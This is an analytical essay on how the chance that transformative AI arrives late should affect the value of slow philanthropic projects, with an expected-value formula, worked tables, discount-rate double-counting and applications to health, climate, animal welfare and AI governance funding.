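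The threshold is higher when the quick project also helps if AI arrives late. A vaccination campaign that finishes next year saves the same lives whether or not AI has arrived by 2060. A slow health programme that is useful only without transformative AI has to achieve more than 1/p times as much as the campaign, where p is now the chance that AI hasn't arrived when the benefits begin. With Ord's 26% for 2060, the programme has to achieve nearly four times as much.

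A planner who states her numbers can still invent a low ratio to justify the quick project she already prefers, and Levin's multipliers show how little evidence there may be for choosing one. She can guard against this by setting the ratio before she sees which project it favours, then checking how high p would have to be to change her decision. If no probability of late arrival would change it, and she can't explain why the slow project would fail even if AI arrived late, the leverage argument isn't the reason for her choice.

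Levin passes the test for his own example, since he gives each period a share and a leverage multiplier. MacAskill and Taylor estimate how much leverage someone would need to justify an early focus, but deliberately leave the probabilities to the reader. Ord gives probabilities but says only that the extra value of acting now is sometimes the larger effect.

None of them can say whether the AI safety field as a whole neglects late arrival. Ord suspects it puts too little into slow projects, while Levin isn't sure its current allocation is far from his leverage-adjusted shares. Delaney suggests analysing how much of the field's effort goes towards each timeline, which would at least clarify what Ord and Levin disagree about.

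## How to calculate the share of a cause's value that depends on late arrival

The comparison between quick and slow projects assumed that each project helped only if transformative AI came early or only if it came late. Most slow projects are less clear-cut. They may deliver some benefits before AI arrives and some afterwards, so valuing them takes a year-by-year calculation.

### The formula

Let b(t) be the benefit a project would deliver in year t in a world without transformative AI. The retention factor r is the fraction of that benefit that still counts once transformative AI has arrived. With probability S(t), AI has not arrived and the project delivers b(t). Otherwise it delivers r × b(t). Adding up the years gives the expected value:

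EV = Σ b(t) × [S(t) + (1 − S(t)) × r]

The value of r is 0 if AI would make the project useless and 1 if AI would make no difference to it. Ord's estimate for Forethought that a book keeps 80% of its value is the simplest case. It has a single payoff date, with r = 0 and S(t) = 80%.

Other writers use similar formulas. Ord's *Robust longterm comparisons* multiplies the value of each moment by the chance that humanity survives until then, to allow for the risk of extinction. His formula has no r because extinction leaves nothing to retain. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* multiplies each year's benefits from global health or animal welfare charities by the probability that AGI has not yet arrived, which amounts to assuming that r is 0.

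The late-arrival share is the part of the expected value that comes from worlds where AI arrives after 2050 or never. To find it, let m(t) be the smaller of S(t) and S(2050). The late-arrival worlds then contribute

Σ b(t) × [m(t) + (S(2050) − m(t)) × r]

and dividing this by EV gives the share. Up to 2050, none of these worlds has transformative AI, so m(t) equals S(2050) and r plays no part. After 2050, AI arrives in some of them, and r applies from then on.

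### A worked example

Suppose a project delivers 1 unit of benefit a year from 2040 to 2079, for a total of 40 units if AI never disrupts it. The numbers in this example are invented. In the table, "about 2043" means arrival between 2035 and 2050, and "about 2070" means arrival during the rest of the century.

| Arrival of transformative AI | Probability | Years before AI arrives | Contribution if r = 0 | Contribution if r = 0.5 |
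|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| About 2043 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 5.4 |
| About 2070 | 20% | 30 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| After 2100 or never | 15% | 40 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Expected value | | | 12.75 | 26.4 |
| Late-arrival share | | | 94% | 49% |

In the 2070 row, for example, the project has 30 normal years and 10 years with AI. If r is 0.5, that makes 30 + 5 = 35 units, and 20% of 35 is 7.

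The formula gives the same totals. S(t) is 60% from 2040 to 2042, 35% from 2043 to 2069 and 15% from 2070. With r at 0, the expected value is 3 × 0.60 + 27 × 0.35 + 10 × 0.15, which is 12.75. Spreading arrivals evenly within each range, instead of assigning each range a single date, would raise the total only to 12.9.

A planner who used only the median date would greatly undervalue the project. If the 25% is spread evenly between 2035 and 2050, the median is 2041. A project that becomes useless in 2041 delivers its benefit for one year, so she would value it at 1 instead of 12.75. The error is smaller if AI leaves half the benefit intact, because she would then get 20.5 instead of 26.4.

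If 5 of the 15 percentage points in the last row represented a collapse that also destroyed the project, the project's value at r = 0 would fall by 2 units, to 10.75.

The example also assumes that AI disrupts the project as soon as it arrives. If disruption came five years after arrival, the project would have 8 normal years in the second row and 35 in the third, and its value with r at 0 would rise from 12.75 to 15. A planner who expects AI to spread slowly can use the dates of disruption instead of the dates of arrival.

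### What the share measures

A high late-arrival share doesn't make a project a high priority. With r at 0, the example project keeps only 12.75 of its 40 units, so it would have to produce about three times as much per dollar as an immediate project, before allowing for AI, to do the same expected good. The foundation's programme is a more extreme case, because its benefits begin in 2060. If AI would make it useless, its late-arrival share is 100% whether the chance of late arrival is 1% or 60%.

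The late-arrival share also differs from the fraction of the expected benefit that people receive in 2050 or later. In the example with r at 0, that fraction is about two-thirds. The late-arrival share is higher, at 94%, because most of the benefits in the 2040s also come in worlds where AI arrives late.

If AI doesn't affect a project, r is 1 and every world contributes in proportion to its probability, so the late-arrival share is S(2050), which is 35% here. That 35% is the baseline for judging the 49% share at an r of 0.5.

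A planner can test how much a project depends on late arrival by calculating what it would be worth if AI were certain to arrive by 2050. She removes the last two rows of the table and rescales the probabilities in the first two to total 100%. With r at 0, the value falls from 12.75 to about 1.2, a loss of 91%. With r at 0.5, it falls from 26.4 to 20.6, a loss of 22%, although the late-arrival share was 49%. With r at 1, it doesn't fall.

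### Different values of r

The retention factor can be above 1. For instance, AI might multiply the value of a long series of medical records by finding patterns that people could not. The factor can also be negative if AI turns a useful project into a harmful one. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to make biological weapons. Publishing research on viruses might therefore save lives before advanced AI arrives but cause deaths afterwards.

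The next table repeats the example for several values of r. The last column shows the value if half the probability of late arrival moves to dates before 2035.

| r | Expected value | Part from late arrival | Late-arrival share | Value after moving half the late probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 5.9 | 11.5 | Over 100% | −1.6 |
| 0 | 12.75 | 12.0 | 94% | 6.75 |
| 0.25 | 19.6 | 12.5 | 64% | 15.1 |
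| 0.5 | 26.4 | 13.0 | 49% | 23.4 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 35% | 40.0 |
| 2 | 67.25 | 16.0 | 24% | 73.25 |

The value from late arrival hardly changes, because those worlds have few years with AI before the project ends. Almost all of the change in the total comes from worlds where AI arrives early.

Moving half the late probability to before 2035 nearly halves the project's value when r is 0, but lowers it by only 11% when r is 0.5. When r is 2, the same shift raises the project's value.

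The late-arrival share stops being useful when r is negative. In the top row, late arrival contributes 11.5 units and early arrival subtracts 5.6, so the share is 194%. A planner should then report the two amounts separately. If r fell below about −0.47, the expected value would be negative and she should reject the project, even though it would do a lot of good if AI came late.

### When r matters more than the tail

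Planners have some basis for S(t) in published forecasts, but they usually have to guess r. Which of the two deserves more research depends on how uncertain each is and how much it affects the result.

For a project with steady benefits, s is the average of S(t) over the project's life (32% in the example). The project keeps a fraction s + (1 − s)r of its full value. Raising r by one percentage point raises that fraction by (1 − s) points, while raising s by one point raises it by (1 − r) points. An error in r therefore matters more than an equal error in s when r is larger than s.

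In practice, the errors in r and s are rarely equal. Suppose a planner thinks r is between 0.2 and 0.8 and s is between 20% and 45%. The project's value ranges from 18 to 35 units if she holds s at 32% and varies r, but only from 24 to 29 units if she holds r at 0.5 and varies s. So she would learn more from studying what AI would do to her project than from reading more forecasts.

If she is confident that AI would make the project almost useless, she needs to study the tail rather than r. With r between 0 and 0.05, the uncertainty about r accounts for less than 2 units, while the same range for s accounts for about 10.

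If she can't narrow r down, she can use its average, provided that r doesn't depend on when AI arrives. An even chance that r is 0 or 1 gives an expected value of 26.4, the same as an r of 0.5. She should average r before calculating the late-arrival share, because averaging the shares for 0 and 1 would give 65% instead of the correct 49%.

But r may well depend on the date. If AI arrives before 2035, nobody will have had time to adapt the project to it, whereas a project that has been running for thirty years might survive more easily. Or AI that arrives later might be more disruptive. Giving each row in the table of arrival dates its own r accounts for either case.

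### Adding a discount rate

Many funders also discount later benefits. At a rate of d a year, they divide the benefit in year t by (1 + d) raised to the number of years they have to wait. This factor multiplies the terms already in the formula:

EV = Σ b(t) × [S(t) + (1 − S(t)) × r] / (1 + d)^(t − 2026)

The table applies several rates to the example. None of these rates includes any allowance for AI.

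| Discount rate | Value if AI never interferes | Value if r = 0 | Late-arrival share if r = 0 | Value if r = 0.5 | Late-arrival share if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0 | 12.75 | 94% | 26.4 | 49% |
| 0.4% | 35.0 | 11.3 | 94% | 23.2 | 49% |
| 2% | 21.1 | 7.2 | 92% | 14.2 | 50% |
| 3% | 15.7 | 5.5 | 91% | 10.6 | 50% |

A discount rate of 3% cuts the project's value by more than half but barely changes the late-arrival share. With r at 0, the slow project now has to produce about 7.3 times as much per dollar to match an immediate one. Discounting accounts for a factor of 2.5, and the chance that AI arrives first accounts for a factor of 2.9.

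*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* combines both effects in a model of how a funder should divide money between fast and slow interventions. In its first example, the best fast interventions do five times as much good as slow ones in their first year but only a quarter as much over the long run, before any allowance for AGI or discounting. The example uses a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, a 75% chance by 2061, and a 3% discount rate for everything other than AGI. Under these assumptions, the funder should spend on both kinds, partly because returns to each diminish with more spending. If the 50% and 75% dates move to 2030 and 2040, the funder should spend more on the fast ones.

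If the funder doesn't discount, the project in the worked example needs a long-run advantage of only about 3.1 times over the fast project, so a fourfold advantage would be enough. At a discount rate of 2%, it would need an advantage of 5.6 times, and the fast project would be the better choice.

### Counting AI twice

Some discount rates already include the risk that AI, or some other upheaval, will make a project irrelevant. Anyone who uses such a rate and also multiplies by S(t) counts the same risk twice.

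Clancy, for example, discounts the future benefits of science at 2% a year, and 1.6 points of that stand for the chance of transformative AGI. A planner using her own timeline distribution should remove the 1.6 points and discount at the remaining 0.4%. In the worked example with r at 0, this gives a value of 11.3. If she kept the full 2% and also applied S(t), she would get 7.2, which is 36% too low.

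She could avoid the problem by keeping the 2% and leaving out S(t), but she would then adopt the timeline implied by the rate. A 1.6% yearly chance of AGI from 2026 leaves a 68% chance that it hasn't arrived by 2050, more than the LEAP experts' 60%. Putting AI into the discount rate also assumes that r is 0, because the rate reduces the whole benefit.

A constant yearly rate can't represent a thick tail either. Suppose she picks the rate that gives the worked example's median of 2041, about 4.5% a year. That rate leaves 33% of the probability after 2050, close to the example's 35%, but only 3% after 2100, compared with 15% in the example. At that rate, the project is worth 9.8 instead of 12.75.

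She can improve the estimate by treating the hazard rate as unknown. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) cites a 1998 result by Sozou. If the hazard is constant but unknown, and higher values are exponentially less likely, the survival probability after n years is 1/(1 + kn), where k is the average of the possible hazards. With a median of 2041, k is 6.7%, and the formula gives a 38% chance that AI arrives after 2050 and a 17% chance that it arrives after 2100. The project is then worth 13.2, close to the original figure.

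Official discount rates can be harder to separate into parts. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), which British officials use to appraise public projects, gives a standard rate of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, made up of 0.5% for society's impatience, 2% because people will probably be richer, and 1% for "catastrophic risk". The rate for health benefits leaves out the 2%, so catastrophic risk makes up two-thirds of the remaining 1.5%.

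*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, points out that this 1% covers existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. A project that AI makes pointless is obsolete, so a funder who combines the Green Book rate with S(t) may be counting that risk twice, by anywhere from zero to one percentage point a year. Over the 34 years to 2060, a full percentage point would remove 29% of a benefit's value.

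The problem also arises outside government. According to a reply under *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*, Giving What We Can adopted the Green Book's rate instead of working out its own. This is a sensible way to save effort, but anyone who adds an AI forecast to such an evaluation needs to know what the rate includes.

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has used a discount rate that includes a component for "temporal uncertainty". In *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, written for the research group SoGive, Sanjay Joshi treats this component as an allowance for catastrophe. He tentatively recommends raising the overall rate from 4% to 4.8%, mostly to allow for more of this risk, which would make deworming programmes look about 15% less cost-effective. He also argues that GiveWell applied the component to only some outcomes. Multiplying every outcome by S(t) could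 then count AI twice for the benefits that already include the component, but would be correct for the others.

Freeman and Groom recommend accounting for obsolescence in the estimate of a project's benefits rather than in the discount rate, as this calculation does by keeping S(t) separate from r. For the first 30 years they propose a rate of 3%, made up of a 2% risk-free rate and 1% added because most projects tend to bring the most benefit when society is doing well. They recommend only 1.5% for projects that protect society in its worst times, such as preparations for a pandemic.

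By the same logic, a rate below 3% might be appropriate for a project that works only without transformative AI. If AI makes people much richer, the project delivers its benefits in the poorer worlds, where they are worth more. But a world without transformative AI needn't be in crisis, so treating such a project as disaster insurance would go too far.

A planner can also count the effect of wealth twice. Suppose she sets r at 0.5 because AI will make the people she helps richer, so her money does them less good. If she also raises the discount rate to account for faster growth from AI, she subtracts the same effect again. She can avoid this by basing the growth part of the discount rate on a world without transformative AI and using r for everything that AI would change.

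## What the tail is worth to particular long-horizon causes

How much a cause depends on late AI arrival varies with when its benefits come and with its retention factor r. The examples here compare a small tail with a large one. Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 puts about a 10% chance on arrival after 2050, while the LEAP experts put about 60% on arrival after 2050 or not at all. The LEAP forecast is for AGI, so the comparison treats AGI and transformative AI as the same event.

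The table is an illustration. The payoff dates simplify each cause, the values of r are guesses, and the calculation applies no discount rate. "Value kept" is the expected value as a percentage of what the project would achieve if AI never interfered. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the lowest r and the second is for the highest.

| Project | Years of benefit | r | Value kept, small tail | Value kept, large tail | Late-arrival share, small tail | Late-arrival share, large tail |
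|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child vaccination | 2027 to 2086 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 79%, 121% | 89%, 111% | 12%, 9% | 64%, 57% |
| Climate mitigation | 2041 to 2100 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 15%, 62% | 47%, 76% | 39%, 14% | 89%, 68% |
| Cage-free reform | 2030 to 2049 | 0 to 0.5 | 23%, 62% | 78%, 89% | 45%, 17% | 76%, 67% |
| Book about AI | Once, in 2031 | 0 to 0.3 | 44%, 61% | 92%, 95% | 24%, 17% | 65%, 63% |
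| New AI research field | Once, in 2036 | 0 to 0.3 | 26%, 48% | 85%, 89% | 40%, 22% | 71%, 67% |

### Child vaccination and other health programmes

A vaccination campaign can finish within a year, but a child it saves in 2027 may live another sixty years, so the illustration counts years of life up to 2086. Most of those years could fall after AI arrives, and they would still count unless AI caused a catastrophe. An r of 0.75 could represent a one-in-four chance that AI kills everyone on arrival, with lives unchanged if it doesn't. An r of 1.25 means AI makes the remaining years a quarter more valuable on average.

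In the comments on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, one reader argued that saving a life might do more good if AI improves health or life expectancy, so a funder should discount life-saving work only for the risk of extinction or global catastrophe. If that is right, the tail hardly matters to a vaccination funder. The late-arrival share is about 60% under the LEAP forecast, but it would be the same for a project that AI didn't affect at all, so its size doesn't show that the tail matters.

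Health programmes also have slower benefits, because healthier children tend to earn more as adults. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* quotes GiveWell's explanation that its discount rate mainly affects these later gains from its malaria, deworming and vitamin A charities. AI could make these gains worth much less by making everyone richer or by replacing human workers.

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* estimates how forecasts of transformative AI should change GiveWell's 4% discount rate, which included 1.4 percentage points for major changes in the world. The essay took two forecasts from 2022 and calculated the constant yearly chance of transformative AI that would produce each. This was 3.8% for Cotra's median of 2040 and 1.9% for the AI Impacts survey's 2059. After a rough allowance for other upheavals, the essay raised the discount rate to 7% for Cotra's forecast and 5% for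 the survey's. The 7% rate cut the estimated value of deworming charities by 45% to 46%, and the 5% rate cut it by 19%.

These cuts assume that r is 0. If the income gains kept half their value after AI arrived, the cuts would be half as large, at about 23% and just under 10%. The constant rate also distorts the tail. The same method gives a yearly chance of 16% when applied to Kokotajlo's median of 2030, which leaves less than a 2% chance that AI arrives after 2050, compared with his 10%. The essay acknowledges that a proper model would track the probability that no major change has happened by each year.

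Few other published adjustments for health programmes seem to include numbers. In 2023, Jenny Kudymowa and James Hu of the research group Rethink Priorities wrote a report for GiveWell, also titled *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*. They recommended raising the rate to 4.3%, mostly because they estimated higher economic growth in poor countries. They found GiveWell's allowance for major changes roughly in line with other organisations' figures.

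Large funders have only recently started asking the question. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, says the vast majority of the funder's work on health, science and growth isn't focused on the possibility that AI will be transformative. It invites research on how health grantmaking should respond to AI, among other topics. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) puts the call's budget at $10 million to $30 million.

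A month later, the funder raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. The main reason, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), is that the funder expects much more money for such work in future, from other donors and from its own main backer. AI is a secondary reason. If people manage AI safely, it could make the world far richer and reduce the need for health aid, so a fixed pot of money does more good if spent sooner. The announcement doesn't separate out AI's contribution to the increase.

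### Climate mitigation

Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions in 2027 prevents a little warming for a very long time. The illustration spreads the benefit evenly over 2041 to 2100. AI might replace much of that benefit by making clean energy and carbon removal cheap, or by making people rich enough to adapt, which could put r as low as 0.1. But power stations and ice sheets respond slowly even when technology improves quickly, and AI's own demand for electricity could raise emissions. Either would preserve more of the benefit of earlier cuts, so r could plausibly be 0.6.

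The size of the tail matters a great deal at the low end of this range. At an r of 0.1, the project keeps 15% of its value under Kokotajlo's forecast and 47% under LEAP's. At 0.6, it keeps 62% and 76%. A climate funder who accepts Kokotajlo's forecast should therefore care more about r than about the exact size of the tail, since raising r from 0.1 to 0.6 increases the project's value about fourfold. Counting benefits after 2100 would make r matter even more, because the chance that AI still hasn't arrived keeps falling.

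### Farmed-animal welfare

Animal welfare has the most developed published method. *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland* estimates what a campaigning charity achieves by persuading companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. For each future year, it calculates how much larger the share of cage-free hens would be with the campaign than without it, and multiplies the difference by the probability that the commitments still matter. It then adds up the results for all years. This is the calculation from the previous section with r set to 0.

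The result depends heavily on how quickly the commitments become irrelevant. The author estimated this mainly from a forecast that people will kill about as many chickens for meat in 2052 as today, but only 12% as many in 2122. Kokotajlo's curve gives only a 10% chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2052. When a reader asked how to allow for short timelines, the author agreed that one could raise the yearly chance that commitments stop mattering.

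Reforms also differ in how soon they start to help. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* estimates that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. According to *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, a slaughterhouse can install a more humane stunning machine and use it at once, while building cage-free barns can take years. Slower-growing chickens can take longer still, because breeders must first raise several generations of parent birds. (A commenter replied that companies have already begun this, so further growth should take only a year or two.)

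In the illustration, a reform pays off from 2030 to 2049. A company's pledge is worth little if the company disappears or AI makes egg farming obsolete, so r could be 0. But farming might continue much as before, and a law might survive when a pledge would not, so the range for r extends to 0.5.

Legal reforms can last for decades. A comment under *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland* cites an analysis of more than 800 US state policies that voters narrowly passed or rejected. Passing a policy made it over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. This is a reason to expect legal reforms to bring benefits well beyond 2049 if transformative AI arrives late, but it can't show whether those laws would survive its arrival.

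An example in the comments on *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* shows how the tail can reverse the ranking of two projects. One helps four animals a year indefinitely, and the other helps five a year for ten years. The first does more good if farming becomes irrelevant in twenty years, but the second does more if that happens in ten.

Both cases assume a known arrival date for AI. If we instead use Kokotajlo's full curve, with an r of 0 and no benefits counted after 2100, the lasting project helps about 39 animals and the ten-year project 25, even though his median is only four years away. This result depends on the 10% chance he gives to AI arriving after 2050. If AI were certain to arrive by then, the ten-year project would help slightly more animals, 22 compared with 21.

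*Transformative AI is not a decisive argument for near term* defends slow animal work in a similar way. It assumes that few people put the chance of the world staying broadly the same for ten years below 10%, and concludes that a slow project should still win if it is worth over five times as much as a quick one. That doesn't quite follow, because at 10% the slow project would need to be worth ten times as much. Five times is enough only if the chance is above 20%. The conclusion holds even on Kokotajlo's forecast, which gives a 26% chance that transformative AI takes more than ten years.

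The same essay's guess is that AI improves the case for quick projects relative to slow ones by a factor of three or four. For a project that pays off after ten years, Kokotajlo's curve implies a factor of 3.8 and LEAP's only 1.2. The essay also gives a reason besides AI to discount slow projects, which is that they depend on many other things lasting, such as funding and political stability.

### Slow work on AI itself

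In Ord's essay for Forethought, a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first reduces the value of his five-year book project to 80% of what it would otherwise be. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, its value would be 44%, and under LEAP's, 92%.

New research fields take longer. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. A field started now that also took ten years to mature would be ready in 2036. It would have a 26% chance of being ready before transformative AI arrives on Kokotajlo's forecast, and an 85% chance on LEAP's. The value of r is probably low, because advice about preparing for AI loses most of its use once AI has transformed the world. It may be above 0 if important decisions remain for years afterwards.

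If technical limits mean that AI never arrives, a health or climate project keeps its full value, but a field devoted to the AI transition will have prepared for something that never happened. For that field, the useful part of the tail is the part where AI arrives late. LEAP's tail includes a 20% chance of no agreed AGI before 2100. If all of that 20% were "never", the field's 85% would fall to 65%.

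Several authors have modelled how timelines should affect spending on AI safety. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a toy model in which the recommended spending is 5% of available money a year for the first decade if the median date is ten years away. If the median is around 2050, recommended spending peaks at 3% a year. If the median is a century away, it is zero for fifty years and about 1% a year after that.

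Precise forecasts may matter less than these differences suggest. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal* models spending to reduce AI risk and finds that small changes in the probability given to short or medium timelines barely affect the best schedule, especially for someone who starts out evenly divided between them. But a planner who is nearly certain of short timelines and switches to medium ones gains about 20% in the model's measure of value. This suggests that ignoring later dates is a worse mistake than getting their probability slightly wrong, although "medium" timelines needn't extend past 2050.

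### Which rankings change

The next illustration shows how many times as much good per dollar each slow project would have to do, before any allowance for AI, to match vaccination. It sets r at the middle of each range, so vaccination has an r of 1 and keeps all its value under both forecasts.

| Project | r | Small tail | Large tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate mitigation | 0.35 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Cage-free reform | 0.25 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
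| Book about AI | 0.15 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| New AI research field | 0.15 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Suppose the funder thinks each of these would do twice as much good as vaccination if AI never interfered. All four then beat vaccination under the forecast with the large tail, but only the book does under the one with the small tail. If each would do three times as much good, all four beat vaccination under either forecast, and if each would do no more good than vaccination, none does.

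The size of the tail also changes how the slow projects rank against each other. If a climate grant and a new AI field would do equal good without AI, the grant keeps 39% of its value under the small tail and 62% under the large one, while the field goes from 37% to 87%. The grant gains less because most of its benefits come after 2050, and even LEAP's experts think AI will probably have arrived by the later decades.

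Changing the guess for r can have the same effect as changing the forecast. If r for climate is 0.6 instead of 0.35, the climate grant needs to do 1.6 times as much good as vaccination with the small tail, the same threshold as with the large tail and an r of 0.35. The comparison also depends on how a funder weighs a child's life against a hen's or against a slightly safer AI transition, and those judgements may differ by far more than the factors in the table.

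Diminishing returns make the rankings even less clear, since a funder can support the best projects of each kind. Tristan Cook's model in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* accounts for diminishing returns and lets the funder react to news. In the published examples, the funder has a 50% chance of getting a year's warning before AGI arrives and, if warned, spends all remaining money on quick interventions. Cook built the model as an illustration and cautions that it is sensitive to its inputs, but a funder who can switch in this way risks less by backing slow projects now.

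### Do the stakes of early arrival outweigh the tail?

Some people would reject this exercise because, if AI decides the long-run future, far more depends on whether the transition goes well than on any vaccine or cage-free barn. Preparing for even a small chance of AI arriving by 2030 would then matter more than everything a slow project could achieve in the tail.

A funder should compare what her money changes, not what is at stake overall, but even a tiny cut in extinction risk can do more good than highly effective health projects. Coefficient Giving now funds health projects that save a year of healthy life for $100, so $1 million buys 10,000 such years. Suppose the 8 billion people alive today have 40 healthy years left on average, or 320 billion years in total. Spending $1 million on AI safety would then do more good than the health projects if it cut the risk of human extinction by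 more than one in 32 million. If the future were worth a thousand times as much as those lives, the threshold would be one in 32 billion.

Many funders don't give future generations that much weight, and some give priority to people in need now. But the first threshold counts only people already alive, so ignoring the far future isn't enough to answer the objection. Funders have better reason to doubt the size of the effect, because nobody can measure a change in risk of one in 32 million, and a badly chosen project could raise the risk. In health, by contrast, GiveWell can draw on randomised trials.

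The objection is also a weaker argument about timing than its supporters may think, because transformative AI would decide the long-run future whether it arrived in 2030 or 2070. High stakes are therefore a reason to work on AI, but whether to favour quick AI work over slow depends on leverage. In their research note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor conclude that preventing an AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years, and that improving the future in other ways probably has the most if it takes longer. They also point out that outreach to school pupils, or support for junior politicians who may rise to national office, pays off mainly on longer timelines.

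Diminishing returns are the best reason for a large funder to keep supporting slow projects. MacAskill and Taylor doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety if automation came by the end of 2027. Once the best AI projects have enough money, the next million may do more good elsewhere. Coefficient Giving is expanding its AI and health spending together, and it has halved the return it requires from health grants so it can make more of them. A small donor hardly changes the returns in any field, so she has less reason to spread her money. If she is confident that AI safety is the best cause, she can give all her money to it, and the tail will affect only her choice between quick and slow AI projects.
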